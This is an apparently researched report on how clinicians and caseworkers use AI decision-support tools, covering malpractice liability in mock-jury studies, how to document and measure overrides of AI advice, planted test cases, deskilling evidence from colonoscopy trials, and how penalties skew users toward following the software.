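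According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected doctors to be able to cite AI advice as a defence for departing from standard care well before courts blamed anyone for rejecting it. Many American courts don't find doctors negligent for following a practice that a respectable minority of the profession accepts, which helps explain why the defence would come first. Following a system's advice becomes an accepted practice once enough doctors do it, but rejecting it becomes negligent only when hardly any respected doctors still work without it.

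As AI use has spread, debate has shifted towards whether doctors may ignore it. Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that AI was not yet part of the standard of care but might soon be. Ueda and colleagues expect that failing to use a high-performing system could become a breach of duty, and that a doctor who overrides one and harms a patient could face significant liability. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, warns that doctors may then defer to AI against their own judgement because they know courts will judge them in hindsight by what the AI could do.

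These are forecasts, and the standard will probably change one use at a time. A tool that finds bleeding on brain scans could become normal practice years before one that suggests unusual drug doses.

### Experiments with a chemotherapy dose

Jurors don't have to share the lawyers' view of standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each person read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case. The software recommended either the standard or the unusual dose, and the doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. Higher ratings meant a lower risk of liability. The analysis used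 1,356 responses. Most of those excluded came from people who had failed comprehension checks, and including everyone gave the same pattern.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also included 248 doctors from four German academic hospitals, because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide a case.

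| Software's advice | Doctor's choice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Gave the unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The effect of the software's advice is clearest when comparing ratings of the same treatment. In 2020, participants rated the standard dose at 5.77 when the software had recommended it and 4.55 when it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference for the unusual dose was also 1.22 points (5.09 against 3.87). Giving the standard dose rather than the unusual one raised ratings by only 0.68 points. Agreeing with the software therefore raised ratings nearly twice as much as giving standard care, which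 a doctor would not expect from the 2019 analysis.

Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among Americans three years later and concluded that it is stable over time, but the effects were much smaller. Agreeing with the software added 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier value, and standard care added 0.29, less than half of the earlier value. This drop makes the 2020 figures a poor guide to how much protection a doctor gets today, but it doesn't prove that people had become less impressed by AI, because the two studies worded the question differently.

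The German doctors were more lenient than the American public, and they rated a doctor who accepted the unusual dose as highly as one who accepted the standard dose. They gave their lowest rating to the doctor who departed from standard care against the software's advice. Only about 62 doctors rated each version, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without AI. They therefore can't show whether accepting the advice protects doctors or rejecting it harms them.

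### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

An experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 did include that comparison. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, most of them at Brown University, asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed finding. One group of 652 read about a brain bleed that led to irreversible brain damage, and another of 682 read about a lung cancer that led to death. The researchers randomly assigned the people in each group to one of five versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient, meaning that they thought the radiologist had not met the duty of care:

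| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors told that 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; jurors told that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in all five versions. When the AI had caught what the radiologist missed, the share of participants siding with the patient rose by 16.6 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 13.5 points in the lung cancer case. Bernstein calls this a possible "AI penalty" (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

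When the AI had also missed the abnormality, its result did not significantly help or harm the radiologist. This suggests that the chemotherapy results may reflect a penalty for contradicting the software more than protection for agreeing with it. But the tasks are different, and jurors may expect a radiologist to see what is on a scan while accepting that the right dose is a matter of opinion.

Even without AI, more than half of the participants sided with the patient. One reason, which *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes from the radiologist Leonard Berlin, is that an abnormality becomes obvious even to lay jurors once somebody has pointed it out, and they then find it hard to excuse an expert for missing it. An AI flag weakens the defence further because the AI marked the abnormality before the harm occurred. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings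 permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer may find the flag years later.

### Why error rates changed jurors' minds

Telling participants about the AI's errors reduced support for the patient in both cases, but much more in the brain bleed case. Bernstein thinks people tend to think of AI as magic and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the 50% figure well, because a flag is weaker evidence that the radiologist should have seen something if half of the flags are wrong.

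This explanation fits the 1% figure less well, because being wrong in only 1% of negative results makes the AI seem reliable. Jurors may instead have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a reliable system also missed it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The 50% figure may also have made some participants too forgiving. In the brain bleed case, the treating doctor was waiting to give a drug that can make bleeding worse, so a warning with an even chance of being right was a strong reason to examine the scan very carefully before allowing the drug. Jurors can infer from the error rate that a competent radiologist would often reject a flag, but not how carefully this radiologist looked before rejecting it.

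### Reading the scan twice

The same team tested the effect of the radiologist's care more directly in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. They gave 282 people one of two versions of the brain bleed case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. In both versions, the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed.

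AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). The rate after two readings was close to the 56.3% that the team had found without AI in a different sample.

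The radiologist who read twice differed in that she formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result and then looked at the images again. Jurors may have given her credit for either step. To get both advantages, a hospital can have radiologists read every scan first and reread only those on which the AI disagrees. This would take much less time than reading everything twice. The study doesn't show whether a second reading helps when the AI also misses the abnormality, and it did not measure whether second readings catch more bleeds. Medical benefit should be the main reason to adopt the practice, with lower legal risk as a secondary one.

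### Perceived control and blame

In a 2025 viewpoint in *JAMA Health Forum*, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue that people see the doctor as controlling how AI is used, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" (quoted in Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). They cite research in which people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, health care organisations or regulators.

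Hospitals expect doctors to use AI to avoid errors but also to know when it is wrong, which Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) describes as an almost "superhuman" burden. Doctors who take extra care not to rely on bad advice are more likely to ignore good advice, and vice versa. *Rx* recommends that organisations provide guidelines for evaluating AI outputs, track where the AI helps and where it fails, share the results with doctors, and let them practise in simulations. In an interview for *Doctors Need Better Guidance on AI*, published by the University of Texas's McCombs School of Business, Patil added that hospital administrators currently give doctors very little help with this.

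The argument resembles Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, but it explains why outsiders blame the operator. The radiologist in the experiments had the images and could have found the bleed. A nurse whose sepsis software gives a falsely low score may have had nothing to find, yet her signature can look much the same to a jury as the radiologist's. The mock-jury studies support the argument only indirectly, because participants judged whether one doctor had behaved properly, not how to divide the blame. Participants who blamed the radiologist might also have blamed the hospital if they had been asked about it.

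### From a questionnaire to a verdict

Researchers use invented cases because real ones are hard to study. According to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), most malpractice cases settle privately, and the rest can take years. But a short written case leaves out much of what decides a trial.

Participants in the experiments answered alone, while real jurors deliberate. If the majority usually persuades the rest, deliberation could widen the differences between conditions. Suppose each of 12 jurors independently favours the patient at the rate found in the brain bleed results. At least seven would initially favour the patient in about 56% of juries when there was no AI, and in about 92% when the AI had flagged the bleed. If those majorities prevailed, a 17-point difference between individuals would become a 36-point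 difference between juries.

Expert witnesses could have the opposite effect. A radiologist testifying for the defence might show the jury how faint the bleed was or explain that colleagues dismiss such flags every day. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that their participants heard no such testimony. Judges also end some cases before a jury hears them.

The experiments also assumed that the patient was harmed, and the chemotherapy studies told participants or clearly implied that the doctor's choice had caused the harm. In a real case, the patient has to prove causation, and many claims fail because the patient can't. A doctor also has to consider how likely harm is. If she is confident that the AI's advice will injure the patient, rejecting it is safer for the patient and usually for her, however a jury might judge her in the unlikely case that she is wrong.

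Experiments are still somewhat relevant to settlements, because lawyers negotiate based on the verdict they expect. If insurers believe that doctors who ignore an AI flag lose in court, they may pay more to settle those cases. That belief could affect doctors even if no case goes to trial.

### The shortage of real cases

No body of case law yet establishes when doctors may, or must, reject an AI finding. Bettelheim reports that experts see few established precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology, and Tacconelli and colleagues cite the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason for using simulations. *Sampson v. HeartWise* offers little guidance because the negligence claim against the doctors went back to the trial court without a ruling on how far they could rely on the report.

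Past technologies suggest that the number of AI cases will grow. Berlin found that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT scans after eight years, and the first over MRI after four. The small number of AI cases so far may reflect the time claims take to arise and reach a judgment more than any reluctance to sue. Doctors and hospitals have to set their practices before courts rule on them, which partly explains the pressure for legal protection.

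### Defensive testing

Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatment mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Doctors who disagree with an AI flag have a new reason to do this, Baird told Penn State Health News, because if they are wrong, the patient's lawyer will use the disagreement against them. Some British general practitioners already expect this pressure. In the survey *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, one said that a patient might sue "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested".

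Suppose an AI system flags 100 brain scans, 50 of which show a real bleed. A radiologist confirms 45 of the bleeds and rejects the other 55 flags, five of them wrongly. Repeating the scan for all 55 patients would find at most five missed bleeds and require 50 unnecessary scans, or at least ten for each bleed found. The repeat scans could be worthwhile when a missed bleed causes brain damage, but they would also delay urgent treatment for stroke patients who have no bleed. Having a second radiologist review the existing images would be faster and might catch many of the same errors.

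Follow-up can therefore be worthwhile even when it also protects the doctor. A hospital can decide in advance which disagreements justify a second opinion, another test or neither, by weighing the harm to patients from too much follow-up against the harm from too little. Doctors who follow that policy have less reason to order a test out of fear, and if the policy proves wrong, the hospital has to explain it.

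### What to write down when disagreeing

Bernstein and Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the double-reading study, recommend transparency and careful documentation, according to AJMC's *AI in Radiology* (2026). Nobody has yet tested how a written explanation affects jurors. But the double-reading study suggests that jurors care about how a doctor reached a wrong conclusion, and they can't consider that if nobody recorded it.

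A useful note answers five questions:

- What did the system recommend or flag?
- Did the doctor form an opinion before seeing it?
- What did she examine afterwards?
- Which specific findings led her to disagree?
- What should happen next, and what would change her mind?

Two sentences can be enough to record why a doctor dismissed a sepsis alert: "Alert seen at 02:10; patient examined, no fever, breathing and blood pressure normal, raised lactate explained by a seizure an hour ago. Repeat lactate at 04:00 and call the doctor if it has not fallen." A standard phrase such as "AI output reviewed, clinical judgement applied" shows only that the doctor knew about the warning.

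A doctor who rejects AI advice should record her reason when she makes the decision, because an explanation added after the patient deteriorates is much less believable. She should also briefly record why she agrees with the AI on important decisions. The *NEJM AI* results give doctors little reason to assume that "the AI missed it too" will protect them.

### Should a hospital disclose error rates?

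The *NEJM AI* experiment gives hospitals a reason to make error rates available, but it tested only one figure for each kind. Disclosing a high rate of false alarms helped the radiologist. If only 5% of the flags from a hospital's AI are wrong, disclosing that rate might make rejecting a flag look worse. A lawyer who introduces the rate only when it helps the doctor also gives the jury a selective picture.

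Hospitals should therefore tell staff a system's error rates before staff start using it, and make the same figures available to patients and courts after a patient is harmed. The figures should come from the hospital's own patients and cover both kinds of error. For the invented sepsis alert, 70% of alerts are false and 1.2% of patients without an alert have sepsis. The software misses one in five patients with sepsis, but the 1.2% figure alone would make it seem almost infallible.

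Disclosure is risky for the hospital, because the figures can show that managers knew how many patients the software missed. A hospital's lawyers may prefer not to have the figures in writing. But a nurse accused of ignoring an alert, or of missing a patient the software didn't flag, needs them to explain her decision.

Jurors also need to know what the alert was for. If they hear only that 70% of alerts are false, they may excuse a nurse who dismissed one without looking. The hospital accepted that many false alarms so that somebody would examine the patient. The false-alarm rate is therefore a reason to forgive a nurse who examined the patient and reached the wrong conclusion, but not one who skipped the examination when she had time to do it.

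## Measuring how well people use the system

Decision support software usually records each recommendation and the user's response, so a manager can easily produce statistics about every user. Most of these statistics are weaker evidence of a user's judgement than they seem.

| Measure | What it can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether the user ever disagrees with the system | Whether the disagreements were right |
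| Share of overrides that were right | Whether departing from the advice helped | Wrong advice that the user accepted |
| Share of wrong advice caught | Whether the user works as a safeguard | Right advice that the user rejected (someone who overrides everything scores 100%) |
| Time spent per case | Reviews too short to be real | What the user did with the time |
| Quality of written reasons | Whether the user relied on facts about the case | Decisions nobody had to explain, and the difference between writing well and deciding well |
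| Performance without the system | Whether the user could judge the case alone | How the user responds to advice |

For the second and third measures, somebody has to establish the right answer afterwards, which the selective labels problem can make impossible.

*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each override and the reason for it. The log is worth keeping, but it omits wrong advice that users accepted and errors that the user and the system both made, and these can be most of the errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second readers of a set of mammograms missed 45 cancers. An override log would show 13 of these misses, where the AI flagged the cancer and the second reader dismissed the flag. In the other 32 cases, the first reader had missed the cancer too,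 so there was no disagreement to log.

### Same override rate, different judgement

Anna and Ben, two hypothetical caseworkers, each handle 1,000 cases with a system that gives wrong advice in 100 of them, and each overrides its advice 80 times.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Overrides that were right | 60 of 80 (75%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) |
| Wrong advice caught | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
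| Right advice rejected | 20 of 900 | 50 of 900 |
| Errors left at the end | 60 | 120 |

Following the advice every time would have left 100 errors. Anna's overrides removed 40 of them, while Ben's added 20 more. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the two apart.

The override rate also depends on how often the system is wrong. A perfect user would override this system in 10% of cases. If an update reduced the number of cases with wrong advice from 100 to 40, the perfect user's rate would fall to 4%, and a manager might mistake that drop for complacency.

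*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that looked for a better measure than how often users agree with a system. It distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Users rely on a system appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Levels of trust and rates of agreement don't measure this ability. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, so researchers know less about how the measures work with professionals.

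The most informative measures require the user's own answer from before the advice appeared. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible outcomes when that answer and the advice conflict and one of them is right: the user can correctly hold firm, wrongly give way, correctly give way or wrongly hold firm. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) turns these outcomes into two scores:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the user switched to the advice, out of those in which the user was wrong at first and the advice was right.
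- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the user kept the first answer, out of those in which that answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Suppose a radiologist records whether she sees a bleed on each of 400 scans, then looks at the AI's answer, and the two disagree on 40. The AI is right on 25 of these, and she switches to its answer on 20 of those 25, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. She is right on the other 15 but keeps her answer on only 6, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. She switches too often when she is right, which her overall switching rate (29 of 40) doesn't reveal. Neither score counts the scans on which she and the AI made the same mistake.

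### Why individual scores mislead

Most users override too rarely for anyone to score them fairly. Suppose a nurse makes 20 overrides in a year and 12 are right. Her score is 60%, and the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20) = 0.60 ± 0.21,

or roughly 39% to 81%. The result is consistent with a nurse whose overrides usually make things worse and with one whose overrides are excellent.

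More data would help, but a manager would need about 194 overrides to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from 50%, and those would take her almost ten years to collect. Distinguishing a nurse at 60% from a colleague at 50% would take about 388 overrides from each. By then the software, the patients and the nurses would have changed.

A league table makes the problem worse because it draws attention to the extremes. Suppose 25 equally skilled nurses are each right in 60% of their overrides in the long run. After 20 overrides each, the highest scorer would typically be at about 80% and the lowest at about 40%, purely by luck. A manager who asked the highest scorer to train the lowest would be acting on a difference in skill that doesn't exist.

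Pooling the overrides solves most of this. The 25 nurses together make 500 overrides, and if 300 are right, the interval is 60% plus or minus about 4 points. The hospital can then be fairly confident that the team's overrides are right more often than not, although it can't conclude this about any one nurse. It can also use pooled figures to compare night shifts with day shifts, or the months before and after an update.

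The 4-point margin assumes that the overrides are independent. If a data fault causes 50 obviously wrong alerts in one week and the nurses reject them all, the team's score rises because of a single event. The safety officer should look at such clusters separately. Pooling can also hide a nurse who is having trouble, but managers have other ways to find her. For example, if she closes every alert within two seconds, they can ask her why without calculating a confidence interval.

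### Planted test cases

Testers can get around both the unknown outcomes and the shortage of errors by planting errors themselves. They can copy threat image projection, a method that airports have used for more than twenty years and that the EDPS recommends. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener either presses a button to report a threat or lets the bag through. The software then shows the screener the result and stores it under the screener's login. A screener who caught the threat examines the bag again without the planted image.

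Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to measure one person reliably. Reliability here is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. On average, a screener had to see 125 images for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person.

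The figures followed a standard formula closely. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Planted cases reduce the problem of small numbers but don't remove it. A hospital that planted one case a week for each nurse would have 52 per nurse after a year, about 42% of the 125 that gave a reliability of 0.7. If nurses varied as much as screeners do, the reliability would be about 0.49, so about half of the variation in their scores would be due to chance.

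Easy cases make it harder still to measure individual performance reliably. As the airport's screeners got better at spotting the planted images, or came to recognise them, their scores bunched together near the top, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had found the same problem when they compared each screener's scores on odd and even days. The correlation was only 0.33 after seven months for cabin bags, where nearly everyone caught the images, but above 0.9 after six months for hold baggage, where the images were harder and more standardised.

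In one study, some cabin baggage screeners never raised an alarm on bags without a planted image, while one did so on 19% of them. A screener who stops every fifth bag will catch more planted guns without being better at telling guns from harmless items. A hospital that tests whether staff catch wrong AI advice should therefore include correct advice too, and count how often staff reject it.

Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% better odds of finding the real item, so the scores are useful. But screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items. One likely reason is that some images look fake. In interviews for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage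 Screening?*, screeners described visible artefacts and threats placed where no terrorist would put them. Buser and colleagues report that screeners found about a third of the images unrealistic. A nurse who catches 90% of planted errors may similarly catch far fewer real ones.

### Planting errors in live clinical work

A fake gun planted in an airport X-ray image can be removed from the screen without affecting the passenger, but a planted sepsis alert sends a nurse to a real patient, who may get unnecessary blood tests or antibiotics before anyone reveals that the alert was fake. Hiding a real alert to see whether staff notice the patient would be indefensible. Planted alerts also take up staff time. At six minutes each, 20 of them would use 120 of the ward's 405 minutes for reviews. Once staff know that some alerts are planted, they may also dismiss a real one as a test.

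Planting test cases in live work is safer when no patient is waiting for the answer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. The radiologists, who had agreed to take part, read screening images in batches, hours or days after the women had left. Each planted case had an invented name and number, and the researchers kept it out of official reports. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal result for a planted case, a message revealed that it was a test. The researchers spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of images. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case.

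They missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to rarity, because people who seldom find a target become less inclined to report one. The two settings differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that tests in which errors are common, like the Pakistani trial, may overstate how many errors people would catch in practice.

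For a sepsis ward, the safer choice is to run the test offline:

1. A senior clinician selects past cases with settled diagnoses and removes the patients' identities.
2. She changes the software's output in a few of them to a mistake it really makes, such as a low score based on yesterday's blood result. She leaves most of the output as it was.
3. Nurses work through the cases in a training copy of the software, during paid time and at the pace of a normal shift.
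4. The software records which errors they caught, which they missed and which correct outputs they rejected.
5. After each case, the screen discloses any planted error and points out the sign that could have revealed it.
6. The safety officer compares the results for each type of error and replaces the cases that almost everyone gets right.

The comparison in the last step is often more useful than the nurses' individual scores. If 20 of 25 nurses miss the outdated blood result, the hospital has found a fault in the screen, but if only the four who joined last month miss it, the problem is in the training. The overall detection rate is probably too high, since nurses who know they are being tested will look harder than they would at four in the morning.

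The ICO suggests a related exercise, "mystery shopping", for organisations that review automated decisions. The organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. The same precautions apply, because a planted benefits application must not delay a real one.

### Peer review without hindsight

Planted cases show how staff respond to errors that someone chose. To judge how staff decide in real cases, a hospital needs colleagues to review those decisions without knowing how the patients fared. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

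When a woman develops breast cancer, radiologists often go back to her earlier mammogram to see whether somebody missed it. According to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, up to half of the cancers in such studies have visible findings on the earlier images, but these findings range from minor marks that look benign to obvious tumours. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share missed run from 10% to 35% and depend partly on whether the reviewers knew about the later cancer. *Why we still miss breast cancers* treats cancers that are visible in retrospect as true errors of perception, which is too hasty when the reviewer already knows where the tumour grew.

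A fair review starts with a random sample of all decisions, including those where the user accepted the advice. Reviewing only the deaths would miss bad decisions that happened to end well. An administrator removes the user's name and everything added to the record after the decision. The reviewer reads what remains and writes down what she would have done before she sees the software's advice and the user's decision. She then judges whether a competent colleague could have made the same decision in the time available. A second reviewer does the same independently. If the two often disagree, the standard is unclear, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming anyone for falling below it.

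Random samples can miss rare errors. Of the 865 patients without a sepsis alert, ten have sepsis. A random sample of 100 would contain about one of them, and nearly three times in ten it would contain none. Once the hospital knows the diagnoses, it can instead take all ten and mix their charts with those of 40 similar patients who had no alert and no sepsis. Reviewers then mark the patients for whom they would have called a doctor. If they mark eight of the ten and only four of the 40, the charts showed visible signs of sepsis. If they mark two of the ten and eight of the 40 (20% of each group), nothing in the charts set the missed patients apart, and it would be unfair to criticise the nurses on the basis of those charts.

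Reviewers see only what somebody wrote down. A nurse may have noticed that a patient was confused but not recorded it, or rushed an examination and recorded it as normal. Occasional observation on the ward can fill some of that gap.

### Do people lose the skill?

Users who rely on a system every day may get worse at working without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about this. The best-known evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, in Poland (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

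In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, but they continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

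Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons why the cause is uncertain. The study was observational, and it is unclear how all the later patients came to be examined without AI. Patients differed between the two periods, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The later group included more men, but men have more adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

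There were also too few examinations to judge individual doctors. The 648 later examinations average about 34 per doctor, which gives an interval of roughly 14 points either side of the average rate. It is therefore unclear whether all 19 doctors got slightly worse or a few got much worse.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

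| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the increase among less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary, but it could still matter on the day the system fails. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out some harm, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

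The trial's figures for individual doctors show how small samples can mislead. Pedersen and colleagues count three of the less experienced doctors as having lost skill. One of them found a polyp in 22 of 96 examinations (22.9%) and then in 3 of 17 (17.6%). If the doctor had found a polyp in one more examination, the second rate would have been 4 of 17 (23.5%), and the doctor would have appeared to improve.

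A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline after the AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. However, doctors may improve through practice alone over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. Together, the studies make loss of skill a plausible risk that a hospital should check for, but they don't establish that it is common or how long it lasts.

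### Testing people without the system

Some lost skills may not matter. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

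His argument works for skills that the technology has made unnecessary. A hospital that relies on nurses to catch its sepsis software's errors can't apply it to recognising sepsis, because the nurses need that skill to notice the ten patients the software misses, and to recognise sepsis when the software is down. An organisation should therefore test the skills its safety plan requires, and can let the others lapse.

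The most important test takes place before the hospital installs the system, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline later. The hospital can give nurses past cases without the software's output, record how many patients with sepsis they identify, and repeat the test every year or so with new cases of similar difficulty. It can also test the same nurses on comparable cases with the output visible to measure what the software adds, and run the software alone on those cases to measure what the nurses add.

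Switching the system off for real patients is harder to justify. Without the sepsis alert, nobody would receive a warning about the 40 patients it normally flags. Days without AI are easier to defend in colonoscopy, where the long-term benefit to patients is still uncertain. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a centre would need about 820 unassisted examinations before the change and another 820 after it. At the Polish rate of 34 per doctor in three months, one doctor would need six years to complete the second 820, so the centre can only measure its doctors as a group.

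The Decoder reports that experts responding to the Polish study called for regular practice without AI as well as monitoring. The offline cases can serve as both practice and monitoring if nurses see the right answers afterwards. The hospital has to pay for the hours nurses spend on these cases, and it should include that expense in the cost of the software when deciding whether to buy it.

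## Setting targets, reviews and consequences for users

Managers who measure how staff use a system usually attach consequences to the results, such as targets, reviews or warnings. These consequences change how staff use their final say. If only staff who override the system have to justify their decisions, following it becomes the safe choice even when its advice looks wrong.

### How sure must a user be before overriding?

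Suppose a caseworker expects a penalty of 10 if she overrides the system and turns out to be wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, she expects only 2, because she shares the failure with the system. The units can stand for anything she wants to avoid, such as a bad review or a formal warning. Let *p* be her confidence that the advice is wrong, and assume again that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right decision. Overriding then costs her 10(1 − *p*) on average and following costs her 2*p*, so overriding is safer for her only when

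10(1 − *p*) < 2*p*, or *p* > 10/12,

which is about 83%.

If the two mistakes harm the client equally, she should override whenever she is more than 50% sure the advice is wrong. But when she is between 50% and 83% sure, she protects herself by following advice she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose she is 70% sure in each of 100 cases, and her confidence is accurate. Following the advice would lead to 70 errors and 140 penalty points, while overriding it would lead to only 30 errors but 300 penalty points.

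Requiring a written justification for every override raises the threshold further. If the effort of writing it counts as 1 against her, she needs to be 92% sure (11/12) before she overrides. If it counts as 2, the threshold reaches 100% and she will never override. If she has to write the same note when she follows the advice, the effort is the same either way and the threshold returns to 83%.

An employer can create this imbalance without meaning to. Suppose the manager would impose a penalty of 10 for either mistake, but reviews every override and notices only one in five of the errors that staff make by following the system. The expected penalty is then 10 for a wrong override but only 2 for following wrong advice. Making the expected penalties equal, whether high or low, would bring the threshold down to 50%, but heavy penalties give staff a strong reason to hide their errors.

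Informal penalties also affect users' decisions. Suppose a nurse on the sepsis ward expects a sharp reply if she calls a doctor at night needlessly, and a penalty twice as bad if she and the software both miss a case. She will call only if she thinks the chance of sepsis is above one third. The hospital's own weighting of the two mistakes would justify a call at just under 5%.

Actual penalties are hard to observe. But mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who missed an abnormality when the AI had flagged it, which suggests that doctors are right to expect some imbalance in penalties.

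### Bail judges and the cost of a lenient mistake

Albright used a change in Kentucky's bail law to study whether advice affects judges' decisions by changing who gets the blame. Judges could already hear whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money, while the risk calculation stayed the same. The data cover about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013.

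A judge who releases someone without money bail looks mistaken if that person is arrested again, but a needless detention stays hidden. In Albright's model, a lenient recommendation makes the visible mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point out that the legislature recommended release without money bail. If recommendations mattered only for the risk information they contain, adding one would have had no effect.

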